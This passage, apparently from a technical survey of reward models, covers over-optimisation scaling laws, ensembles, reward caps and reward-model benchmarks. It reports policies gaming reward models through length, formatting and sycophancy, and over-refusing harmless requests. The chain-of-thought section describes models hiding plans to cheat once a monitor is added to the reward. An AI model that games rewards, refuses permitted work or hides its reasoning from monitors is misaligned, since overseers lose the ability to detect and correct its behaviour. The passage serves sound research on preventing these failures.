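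PRIME, the best version of PURE and PAPO all keep an answer check, so none of them shows that learned process rewards can replace one. The remaining dispute is over how much such rewards add when answers are available, and whether the improvement justifies the extra resources. PURE's scorer reads each solution once, which takes little computation. PAPO needs a reference solution for every problem and a 20-billion-parameter judge to assess every correct answer while training a 7-billion-parameter policy. Its comparisons with GRPO measure training in steps and leave out the judge's computation, which could instead have been used for more samples or for harder problems where an answer check still provides a training signal.

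## What happens when a reward model is optimised too hard

In the PURE and PAPO experiments, some policies solved fewer and fewer problems as their scores from a learned reward model rose. This is over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

A reward model can be accurate on average and still be a poor target for optimisation. A response can get a top score because it is very good or because the model overrates it, and the harder a policy is optimised for top scores, the more overrated responses it produces. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, distinguishes this problem from ordinary estimation error. Even a reward model that fits the preference data closely may be unreliable once training starts to maximise its scores.

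Random noise alone doesn't make quality fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the share of an increase in score that reflects real quality is

Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(noise) )

If quality has a variance of 4 and the reward model's error is uncorrelated with it and has a variance of 1, each extra point of score brings 0.8 points of quality on average. Quality can fall as the score rises only if the errors are worse among the responses that optimisation reaches than among ordinary ones.

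*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses. The reference policy writes a good response 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% and a poor one 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score, which could measure something like a confident tone. If the spurious score is 1 for the poor response and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the poor response gets the highest reward.

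This reward model would correctly rank about 92% of pairs of different responses from the reference policy, because the poor response is rare. The table shows how the optimal policy changes as the KL penalty coefficient decreases.

| KL penalty coefficient | Good response | Poor response | Mean reward | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
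| 0.05 | 75% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Light optimisation against a reward model mostly replaces mediocre responses with good ones, but strong optimisation replaces the good ones with a poor response that the reward model scores highly. The mean reward does not show this drop in quality.

### The gold-model experiment

Measuring this effect with human judges would be very expensive, because the differences can be small and every point on the curve needs its own judgements. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" model and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest.

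The researchers then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-N and PPO, and tracked both scores. The gold score rose and later fell. Two formulas described its gain R:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. (This β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty.) Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the one for best-of-N after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

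### Where quality peaks

For best-of-N, a short calculation gives the divergence. Rank every response the policy could write by its reward, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The rank u of a random response is uniform, while the rank of the best of N has density N · u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the selected responses:

KL = log N + (N − 1) · E[ log u ] = log N − (N − 1)/N

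The last step holds because log u averages −1/N for the best of N samples. For best-of-16, the divergence is ln 16 − 15/16 = 1.84, so d is 1.35.

Gao and colleagues treat this formula as exact, but that is true only if no two samples are identical or have the same reward. Otherwise, it gives an upper bound on the divergence. In Ana's problem, if A, B and C are the only possible responses and A has a probability of 0.5, best-of-16 with a good scorer almost always returns A, so the divergence is about log 2, or 0.69.

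The gain d(α − βd) peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α/(2β), and its value there is α²/(4β). The table uses α = 1 and two invented values of β.

| Samples | d | Gain if β = 0.2 | Gain if β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

Doubling β moves the peak from about 1,400 samples to about 12. At the higher β, the response that the reward model scores highest out of 1,400 is no better than one picked at random. In the experiments, β fell steadily as the reward models got larger, so larger models could be optimised further before quality declined.

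For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. PPO needed much more divergence than best-of-N to reach its peak, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

Gao and colleagues also varied the data, the policy and the KL penalty. Reward models of every size barely beat chance until they had about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same data didn't. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

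The KL penalty in the standard training objective kept the policy closer to its starting point, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same as without the penalty. In this experiment the penalty worked like stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on the training settings.

### Later evidence on the scaling laws

Policies trained by DPO can be over-optimised too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that over-optimisation can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

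The main revision concerns the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. The argument treats optimisation as a selection problem. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the quality of any others. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 2M responses is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average, and the policy can't reliably do better than that however far it moves. Under this rule, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only 22%.

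They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the peak gold score on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 samples per prompt. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, √log M fit better than log M, at least with noiseless labels. The abstract's range of 97% to 99% leaves out the noisy-label fits, which explain 94.7% to 96.3%.

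Aouad and colleagues' theorem predicts that extra optimisation eventually stops improving quality but never reduces it, because the proof uses the best possible estimate of quality given the comparisons. A trained reward model falls short of this ideal, which could explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy, so the rule still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

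### The errors that policies exploit

Length is the standard example. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy can then move to lengths where the pattern no longer holds. Length may also have been only a symptom of quality, since informative answers tend to be long but padding doesn't make an answer informative. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimised policies produce very long answers where a short one would have been better. The 2024 paper on direct alignment found that smaller models, and models allowed little divergence, relied more on simple features such as length.

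Formatting works the same way. Headings and lists help in some answers, but a reward model that scores them highly in every answer encourages the policy to use them even where they don't help.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that settle on one high-scoring template whatever the input, and others that refuse harmless requests because the rewards are lopsided. For example, suppose refusing a harmful request earns 1, answering one earns −1, answering a harmless request earns 0.2, and refusing one earns 0. If 10% of ambiguous requests are harmful, refusing all of them earns more on average (0.10) than answering all of them (0.08). The paper also compared models before and after reinforcement learning. An independent check rejected a larger share of responses among the samples whose reward had risen than among the samples as a whole.

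A bias towards agreeing with the user is harder to detect, because the error may be in the labels. If annotators prefer being told that they are right, a reward model that favours agreement has learned its data correctly, and more comparisons of the same kind would only reinforce the error. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't capture this type of over-optimisation, in which labellers choose responses that only appear to match their intent. Their gold model defines quality, so its mistakes count as correct.

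With a rubric, the policy can exploit whatever the criteria leave out. In the dizziness example, it could drop the warning signs to make room for the listed items.

A judge that looks for errors can also accept an answer that contains nothing to check, as PURE's process model did with empty replies. Generative judges can be exploited too, as in the PAPO experiment that used only the judge's scores. As a simple safeguard, a program can confirm that the response contains an answer before any judge scores it.

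### Ensembles and pessimism

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same response. A developer can average the scores or use the lowest one. Either way, the policy gains less from a mistake that only one model makes.

Averaging the scores of several reward models doesn't remove the errors they share. Suppose quality has a variance of 4, each model's own errors have a variance of 1, and the errors common to all the models also have a variance of 1. By the formula for noise above, 67% of an increase in one model's score reflects better quality. Averaging five models raises this to 77%, but even an unlimited number can't raise it above 80%. Taking the lowest score doesn't remove shared errors either. If three models give a padded answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and a better, shorter answer 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, the padded one still wins by 0.8 to 0.7.

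Reward models in an ensemble are likely to share errors when they learn from the same preference data or start from the same base model. Consistent with this, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Coste and colleagues also found in 2024 that ensembles help.

Pessimism subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each response's score. If one response scores 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.4 and another scores 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.1, subtracting half the uncertainty gives 0.70 and 0.75, so best-of-N picks the second. Huang and colleagues applied pessimism to best-of-N in 2025, and Aouad and colleagues list the resulting method among those that can reduce over-optimisation. They also cite a 2023 proof that a policy trained on the ordinary Bradley–Terry estimate can fail where a pessimistic version succeeds, provided the data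 cover the relevant responses.

A pessimistic method penalises responses whose reward is uncertain, so it depends on a good estimate of where the reward model is unreliable. If that estimate comes from disagreement within an ensemble, it misses errors that all the models share. The penalty can also reject an unusual response that is better. For best-of-N, a simpler precaution is to have people compare the selected responses at several values of N and to stop where quality levels off.

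### Capping rewards, correcting length and retraining

A cap removes the incentive to push the score beyond a certain level. In the three-response example, capping the reward at 0.54 makes the good response and the poor one tie. Strong optimisation then produces the good response 96% of the time, because it was far more common before optimisation. Mean quality reaches 0.88, higher than in any row of the table. But a cap of 0.7 would change nothing, and a cap of 0.36 would make all three responses tie, so the developer has to know roughly where high scores stop being trustworthy.

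A gentler option is to pass the reward through a logistic function. Raising the original reward from 5 to 10 then adds less than 0.01 to the transformed reward, so extreme scores bring the policy little extra reward. This can help in reinforcement learning, but it makes no difference to best-of-N because the responses keep the same ranking.

Correcting for length targets one known error. The 2024 paper on direct alignment added a length correction to the training objective and compared win rates at different divergences. The correction changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence, but it didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. This is good evidence that length isn't the whole problem. When extra length no longer raises the reward, the policy can still exploit formatting, tone or anything else that the reward model overrates.

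Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses deals with the cause more directly, since it supplies labels for the region that the policy has moved into. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, the gold score should rise by an extra

β · d · log k

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 2, one round gives a gain of 1.31, while four rounds would give 2.69. The paper did not test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Extra rounds also don't change the loss from random noise, since α accounts for that.

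The slow growth in Aouad and colleagues' rule doesn't necessarily apply to retraining, because their proof assumes that the developer picks pairs of responses without any information about their quality. A retrained policy produces better responses to compare. But each round needs new labels, and if annotators favour flattering or padded answers, the new labels will contain the same error.

### Scoring the chain of thought

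A reasoning model's chain of thought sometimes contains a plan to cheat. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and final outputs. Developers disagree about whether the results of this monitoring should also affect the reward.

The argument for scoring the reasoning predates these monitors. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is safer than outcome supervision because it rewards the model for reasoning in ways that people endorse. Outcome supervision would also reward a solution that passes a test by exploiting a flaw in it.

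The main objection is that a scorer can evaluate only what the model writes. In the example below, which uses invented detection rates, cheating always earns the task reward of 1, honest work earns it 30% of the time, and a monitor subtracts 2 whenever it detects a plan to cheat.

| Behaviour | Task reward | Chance of detection | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | 90% | −0.8 |
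| Cheats without writing it down | 1 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Works honestly | 0.3 | 0% | 0.3 |

The penalty makes honest work earn more reward than open cheating, but hidden cheating earns the most unless the monitor detects more than 35% of the hidden cases. Meanwhile, the developer sees fewer plans to cheat and may conclude that the problem has gone away.

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reviews 2025 experiments in which adding a chain-of-thought monitor to the reward led models to hide their reward hacking. In another 2025 study, training against a monitor made models harder to monitor even after controlling for accuracy. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, warns that readable reasoning may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

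In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for reinforcement learning. One is to hide the chain of thought from automated graders so that models don't learn to evade monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning and alert staff, provided its verdict doesn't affect the reward.

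OpenAI disclosed that graders had read the models' reasoning during some of the training of its recent models, and presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Some exposure to graders may therefore do little harm, especially if the graders aren't checking for signs of bad intent.

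Hiding the reasoning from graders doesn't guarantee that it stays readable, either. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) trained models on mathematics and formal proof tasks with a reward for the task alone. The reasoning still became obscure, and the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply. Adding the monitor to the reward made both effects faster and stronger. An additional reward for how much information the chain of thought carries about the output kept the reasoning monitorable. With it, cheating never emerged on the mathematics tasks and was substantially reduced, though not eliminated, on the proofs.

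These results are evidence against penalising bad thoughts, but they don't support a ban on every reward that depends on reasoning. The monitors were looking for misbehaviour, not arithmetic errors, so the results don't show that marking "4 × 3 = 14" as wrong teaches a model to hide anything. A developer can score the steps of the solution a user sees and leave the chain of thought before it unscored. This separation is imperfect, though. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* also cites a 2026 finding that supervising only the output can teach models to obscure their reasoning, and that this carries over to other tasks.

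## How reward models are tested

Over-optimisation doesn't show up in the reward model's own scores, so developers need tests whose labels come from another source. The tests that need the fewest resources use a fixed set of responses. In a pairwise test, the reward model scores a better and a worse response to the same prompt, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better one scores higher. Solutions A and B to Ana's problem would make such a pair. In a step-level test, a process reward model has to find the first mistake, which for B is in the last line.

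A developer can also test a reward model by using it to choose among N new responses, guide a search or train a policy, and then checking the resulting answers. This is closer to real use but takes more compute, especially for training. Most published scores therefore come from fixed test sets, and these scores are useful only if they predict how well the reward model works in practice.

### Choosing the better response

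*RewardBench* (2024) was the first broad benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected response, so random guessing scores 50%. Many pairs came from existing test sets, and the developers checked labels by hand. The CAMEL judge scored 92.8 on it in 2026, which leaves little room for improvement.

The remaining errors on RewardBench are hard to interpret because its labels are uncertain. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked three people to judge a sample of RewardBench pairs for their paper *RMB*. The judges agreed with the labels on 74.8% of pairs about helpfulness and 89.1% of pairs about harmlessness. A model that scores above 90% matches the labels more often than the human judges did, so further gains may reflect familiarity with the dataset more than better judgement.

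*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives most prompts one correct response and three wrong ones, which lowers the chance level to 25%. If a model ranks the correct response above each wrong one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it ranks the correct response first on only 0.9³, or 73%, of these prompts. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, but part of that drop comes from the four-response format.

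About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unused questions from real users. The labelling method depends on the domain:

- For factual accuracy, two language models judge each response separately, and the response counts only if they agree.
- For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", a program checks the constraint.
- For mathematics, a majority vote proposes the labels and a person checks every item.

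Another domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose a reward model gives "red" a score of 0.9, "green" 0.5 and the wrong answer "beige" 0.4. It ranks both right answers above the wrong one, but loses marks because the gap between "red" and "green" is larger than the gap between "green" and "beige". Training with such a model would push a policy towards "red" more strongly than away from wrong answers.

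Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest score in the paper's table, at 84.1. The best score at launch was probably lower, because this model scores 66.3 on precise instructions, while leading models scored below 40% according to the paper's introduction.

According to Wu, RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices small changes in content and ignores differences in style. For example, an item might pair a plain, correct solution ending in 28 with a neatly formatted, wrong one ending in 38. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) claims state-of-the-art results with an average of 79.2%, but the judge from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) scored 87.1%.

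RMB covers 49 kinds of request from real users, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. To label the responses, GPT-4 listed five features that a good answer to each query should have, then rated each response on a five-point scale. Each pair contains two responses whose ratings differ, but by less than 2.5 points. People agreed with the labels on 75.4% of helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs.

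RMB also has lists of one winning response and at least two losing ones. A model passes a list only if it ranks the winner above every loser. With two losers, a model that scores responses at random passes a third of the time, but a judge that picks at random in each comparison passes a quarter of the time. This may help explain why generative models lost more accuracy than scalar ones on the lists. When RMB launched, GPT-4o had the highest overall score, 73.8, perhaps helped by labels from a related model.

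Zhou and colleagues also conclude that it is hard for a reward model to be good at both helpfulness and harmlessness, because the top ten models' rankings on the two goals had a correlation of −0.57. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the ten were picked for their overall scores, a model weak on one goal would have to be strong on the other to make the top ten, which would tend to produce a negative correlation.

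*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that avoids labels from language models. One part has 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The other has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each prompt, all from the same language model. The researchers generally dropped prompts that the model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time.

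Athene-RM-70B led at launch with 69% on pairs of one right and one wrong response, where guessing scores 50%. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which has 340 billion parameters, scored 49% on code, no better than guessing. *GPRM* (2026) reports that a process model with 4 billion parameters comes close to Athene-RM-70B's average, though it trails by eight points on mathematics.

These launch scores date from 2024, before stronger reward models such as Skywork-Reward-V2.

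### Finding the wrong step

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first error in a mathematics solution, using solutions labelled by experts. For a four-step solution, a process model can pick one of the steps or answer that there is no error, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. OpenAI's o1-mini already scored 87.9 in the Qwen team's comparison of January 2025.

PRMBench tests whether process models can detect many specific types of error and summarizes the results in a PRMScore. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that this score can hide poor error detection. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen process model had a PRMScore of 65.5. It accepted 95.4% of correct steps but rejected only 30.7% of wrong ones, while guessing would reject half. Combining these two accuracies as ProcessBench's F1 does gives only 46.4.

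The problem would be even harder to see from plain accuracy. If 20% of steps were wrong, this model would be right about 82% of the time, barely better than the 80% for a model that accepts every step. The paper attributes the bias partly to training data in which most steps are correct, as in PRM800K.

Newer benchmarks test other subjects and specific biases. GR-Ben covers science and logic, while PRM-BiasBench tests whether controlled changes to solutions can manipulate a process model's scores, according to Liu and colleagues. *LSR-Ben* (2026), which also covers science and logic, points out a practical difficulty in testing scalar process models, which is that someone has to choose the score below which a step counts as wrong. If the steps of solution B score 0.98, 0.97, 0.65 and 0.03, a cutoff of 0.5 correctly places the first error at the fourth step, but a cutoff of 0.7 places it at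 the third.

### Predicting best-of-N results

Zhou and colleagues had scalar reward models pick the best of five responses, then ranked the reward models by how well their picks did on outside tests. They compared this ranking with the rankings from benchmarks using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

Liu and colleagues summarise RewardBench's correlations with these best-of-N results as ranging from about −0.4 to 0.4, while RMB's ranged from about 0 to 0.7. RMB's lists generally predicted the results better than its pairs did. But RMB's leaderboard has fewer than ten scalar models, so a correlation of 0.4 in either direction can easily arise by chance.

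In a much larger experiment, Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick from 16 responses per prompt, all written by one 8-billion-parameter policy, on seven tests including mathematics, code and factual questions. The average score of each reward model's picks had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. The reward models ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get, so the benchmark may be less reliable for comparing the few best models.

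### Predicting the result of training

Frick and colleagues tested nine reward models by training policies with them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the responses, and its top choice became the preferred response in a pair, while the other was drawn at random from the ranking. The researchers then used DPO to train a copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs and put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes.

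| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE's checkable answers | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (original policy) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
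| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

The Arena scores have a margin of error of about 10 points, so four of the nine reward models brought no measurable improvement. The best policy scored 38 points above the original, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 55% of comparisons. The larger InternLM2 model was more accurate than the smaller one but produced a clearly worse policy.

The two columns of the table correlate at about 0.60, or 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B. Accuracy on human votes predicted the outcome better, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their best measures. With nine models, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The benchmark votes and the final votes also came from the same website, so the correlation may partly reflect its users' tastes.

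RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results. This suggests that a small lead near the top of RewardBench means little. It doesn't show that the benchmark fails to separate good reward models from bad ones, because the researchers had chosen models that already did well on it.

A reward model's score in its weakest category may matter more than its average score. When Frick and colleagues scored each model by its results in its worst categories, the correlation rose to as much as 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category during training.

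Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that scored 54.1 on a set of nine tests. Very low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor training results. But reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies with similar scores, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO.

The reward model's origin mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different fine-tuned versions of the same Llama 3.1 base model. They also dropped when the two were trained on different prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models therefore improved the policy only slightly. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a successful reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

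### Six process models, two policies

Liu and colleagues ran a similar check on six process reward models, including Math-Shepherd's and one from the Qwen team, comparing their ProcessBench scores with their usefulness on 500 MATH problems. They used each model to select from finished solutions, to guide a beam search and to guide a Monte Carlo tree search. Doing this with two 7-billion-parameter policies gave six downstream tasks.

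Models with higher ProcessBench scores tended to do better, but Skywork-PRM-7B, which had a middling score, came first in four of the six tasks. The ranking of the models also changed with the policy. Six models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, since a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The Qwen team had earlier found a correlation of about 0.52 between ProcessBench and best-of-N results.

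A mismatch is plausible because the tasks require different abilities. A reward model can misidentify the faulty line in solution B and still be useful for best-of-N, as long as it scores B below A. A model could also be good at finding errors in the benchmark's solutions but bad at judging solutions from a policy that writes in another style. Best-of-N also has a weakness, since it gives full credit for choosing solution C.

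### Accuracy and the spread of scores

Liu and colleagues also cite work in which a moderately accurate reward model trained a better policy than a more accurate one. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that this can happen because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the speed of training also depends on how far apart they are.

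Suppose a policy writes A and B with equal probability, and two reward models both rank A higher. One scores them 0.9 and 0.1, the other 0.51 and 0.49. Both are perfectly accurate on this pair. If p is the probability of A, the reward variance is

p(1 − p) · (r_A − r_B)²

which is 0.16 for the first reward model and 0.0001 for the second. In plain policy-gradient training, the initial push towards A is proportional to p(1 − p) · (r_A − r_B). This is 0.20 for the first and 0.005 for the second, so the second policy starts to improve 40 times more slowly.

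Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of the variance to the power −1/3. In the example, the variance is 1,600 times smaller, so this minimum is about 12 times longer. The result also applies to true quality, which can't rise quickly if the policy hardly moves.

The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If another policy writes A 99% of the time, the first reward model's variance drops from 0.16 to 0.006. A reward model can therefore work well for one policy and poorly for another, and a benchmark that uses fixed responses can't detect the difference.

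A second theorem shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks no more than 2/n of all pairs correctly, where n is the number of possible responses. With 100 responses, that is 99 of 4,950 pairs, which is the number of pairs that include any given response. A model could therefore rank nearly every pair wrongly and still train a policy quickly, provided it scores one good response far above the rest. The proof assumes an idealised policy with a separate parameter for every response, but in experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, accuracy alone also didn't determine how fast policies improved.

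GRPO normalises rewards within a group, which removes the difference between the two reward models in the two-response example, because both then give A an advantage of +1 and B −1. The theorem covers the objective without normalisation, so its time bound doesn't directly apply to GRPO, although Razin and colleagues report that the practical implications extend to such methods.

Spread can still matter because normalisation magnifies noise along with real differences. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the first reward model still ranks A above B almost every time, but the second does so only 61% of the time. A wide spread does harm when the ranking is wrong, though, because a reward model that scores B far above A will train the policy in the wrong direction faster than one that scores B slightly higher.

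### Matching the test to the job

A useful test of a reward model uses responses from the policy whose outputs it will score. For example, a developer choosing a reward model for best-of-16 sampling could sample 16 responses to each of 200 prompts and check which are correct. If a random choice is correct 50% of the time, the reward model's choice 65% and a perfect selector's choice 80%, the reward model achieves half of the possible gain over random choice. With 200 prompts, the 65% figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so detecting small differences between reward models would take more prompts.

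A reward model should be tested for its intended use. A pairwise score is weak evidence that a process model can guide a search, and a good best-of-N result doesn't guarantee that a reward model will work well for training. For training, the developer should also check how well the scores separate responses to the same prompt, then do a short training run and measure the quality of the trained model's responses without the reward model.

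The test prompts should come from the domain where the reward model will be used, because an average score can hide a serious weakness in one domain, as Nemotron's result on code shows. For open-ended tasks, the developer also has to decide whose preferences or criteria define a good answer. RubricBench found a gap between human-written rubrics and those that judges write themselves, so a test that supplies good criteria will overrate a judge that has to write its own in practice.

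## Difficulties with data, generalisation and long tasks

A good test can show that a reward model suits a particular policy and purpose, but it can't make the training labels fair or guarantee that the model will work on a new subject or a much longer task. Four of the surveys, written between April 2025 and August 2026, discuss these problems, and their lists overlap a good deal.

### What the surveys list

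All four surveys cover unreliable or expensive labels, poor results on unfamiliar inputs, a bias towards long answers, and over-optimisation. Each covers some of these problems in more depth than the other surveys do.

| Survey | Labels | Unfamiliar inputs | Point of special emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Annotators differ in expertise, and ratings can conflict with rankings | Process models generalise poorly | Bias when related models write and score the data |
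| Pan and colleagues | AI labellers favour their own writing | The policy moves away from the training data | Explanations that don't reflect how the model reached its answer |
| Zheng and colleagues | People may be unable to check the hardest steps | Each field needs its own definition of a step | Blind spots shared by reward model and policy |
| Liu and colleagues | Making the data can cost more than training | New styles, harder questions, new fields | Upkeep after deployment |

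Of the four, only Pan and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate difficulty. An explanation is faithful if it describes how the model reached its answer. Solution A to Ana's problem could be correct but unfaithful if the model had recalled the answer, 28, and then written steps to fit it. A reward model receives only the text, so it can't distinguish a faithful solution from an unfaithful one with the same wording.

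Parts of the earlier lists are now out of date. In April 2025 Zhong and colleagues described standard benchmarks for reward models as nascent and listed agents and multimodal rewards as future directions. Several large benchmarks have appeared since, and the August 2026 version of Liu and colleagues' survey covers trained reward models for search agents, images and video.

Some projects have reduced the computing time needed to produce step labels, but this is not yet typical. Liu and colleagues list one model, Athena-PRM, whose data took 10 hours to produce on eight GPUs, compared with 20 days for Monte Carlo labelling. Another project used about 2,457 GPU-hours to make its data and only about 120 to train the reward model.

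### Whose preferences a reward model learns

People often disagree about which response is better, as the labelers for InstructGPT did more than a quarter of the time. Some disagreement comes from differences in expertise, as Zhong and colleagues note, and better annotators can reduce it. Other disagreement comes from differences in taste, in which case neither label is wrong.

Suppose 70% of people prefer a brief email and 30% prefer a detailed one. A Bradley–Terry model that fits these choices perfectly scores the brief email higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which accurately records the split. Optimising that score can still eliminate the detailed emails that the minority prefers. Best-of-N picks a brief email whenever the samples include one. If the reference policy writes each kind half the time, the optimal policy writes the brief one 70% of the time with a KL coefficient of 1,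 but 99.98% of the time with a coefficient of 0.1.

Labels from a language model can hide the disagreement entirely. If the labeller always picks the brief email, the reward model's training data contain no sign that anyone wanted the detailed one. Zheng and colleagues describe a related "echo chamber" effect, in which a policy and a reward model with similar training share misconceptions, so the reward model reinforces the policy's mistakes.

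Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, measured which groups' opinions seven open reward models resemble. The main test uses 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew opinion surveys in the United States, along with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The reward model scores every possible answer to a question, and a softmax turns the scores into a distribution:

P(c) = exp(r_c) / Σ exp(r)

Here r_c is the reward for answer c, and the sum runs over all the answers. Elle then compares this distribution with a group's actual answers. For answers with a natural order, the comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how many places it moves. With N possible answers, the alignment score is

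alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

averaged over the questions. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

In the invented example below, one reward model gives "agree" a reward of 1 and each of the other two answers a reward of 0, so its distribution over the three answers is 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The second model gives all three answers the same reward.

| Group | Agree, neutral, disagree | Alignment with the model that favours "agree" | Alignment with the indifferent model |
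|---|---|---|---|
| Divided group | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
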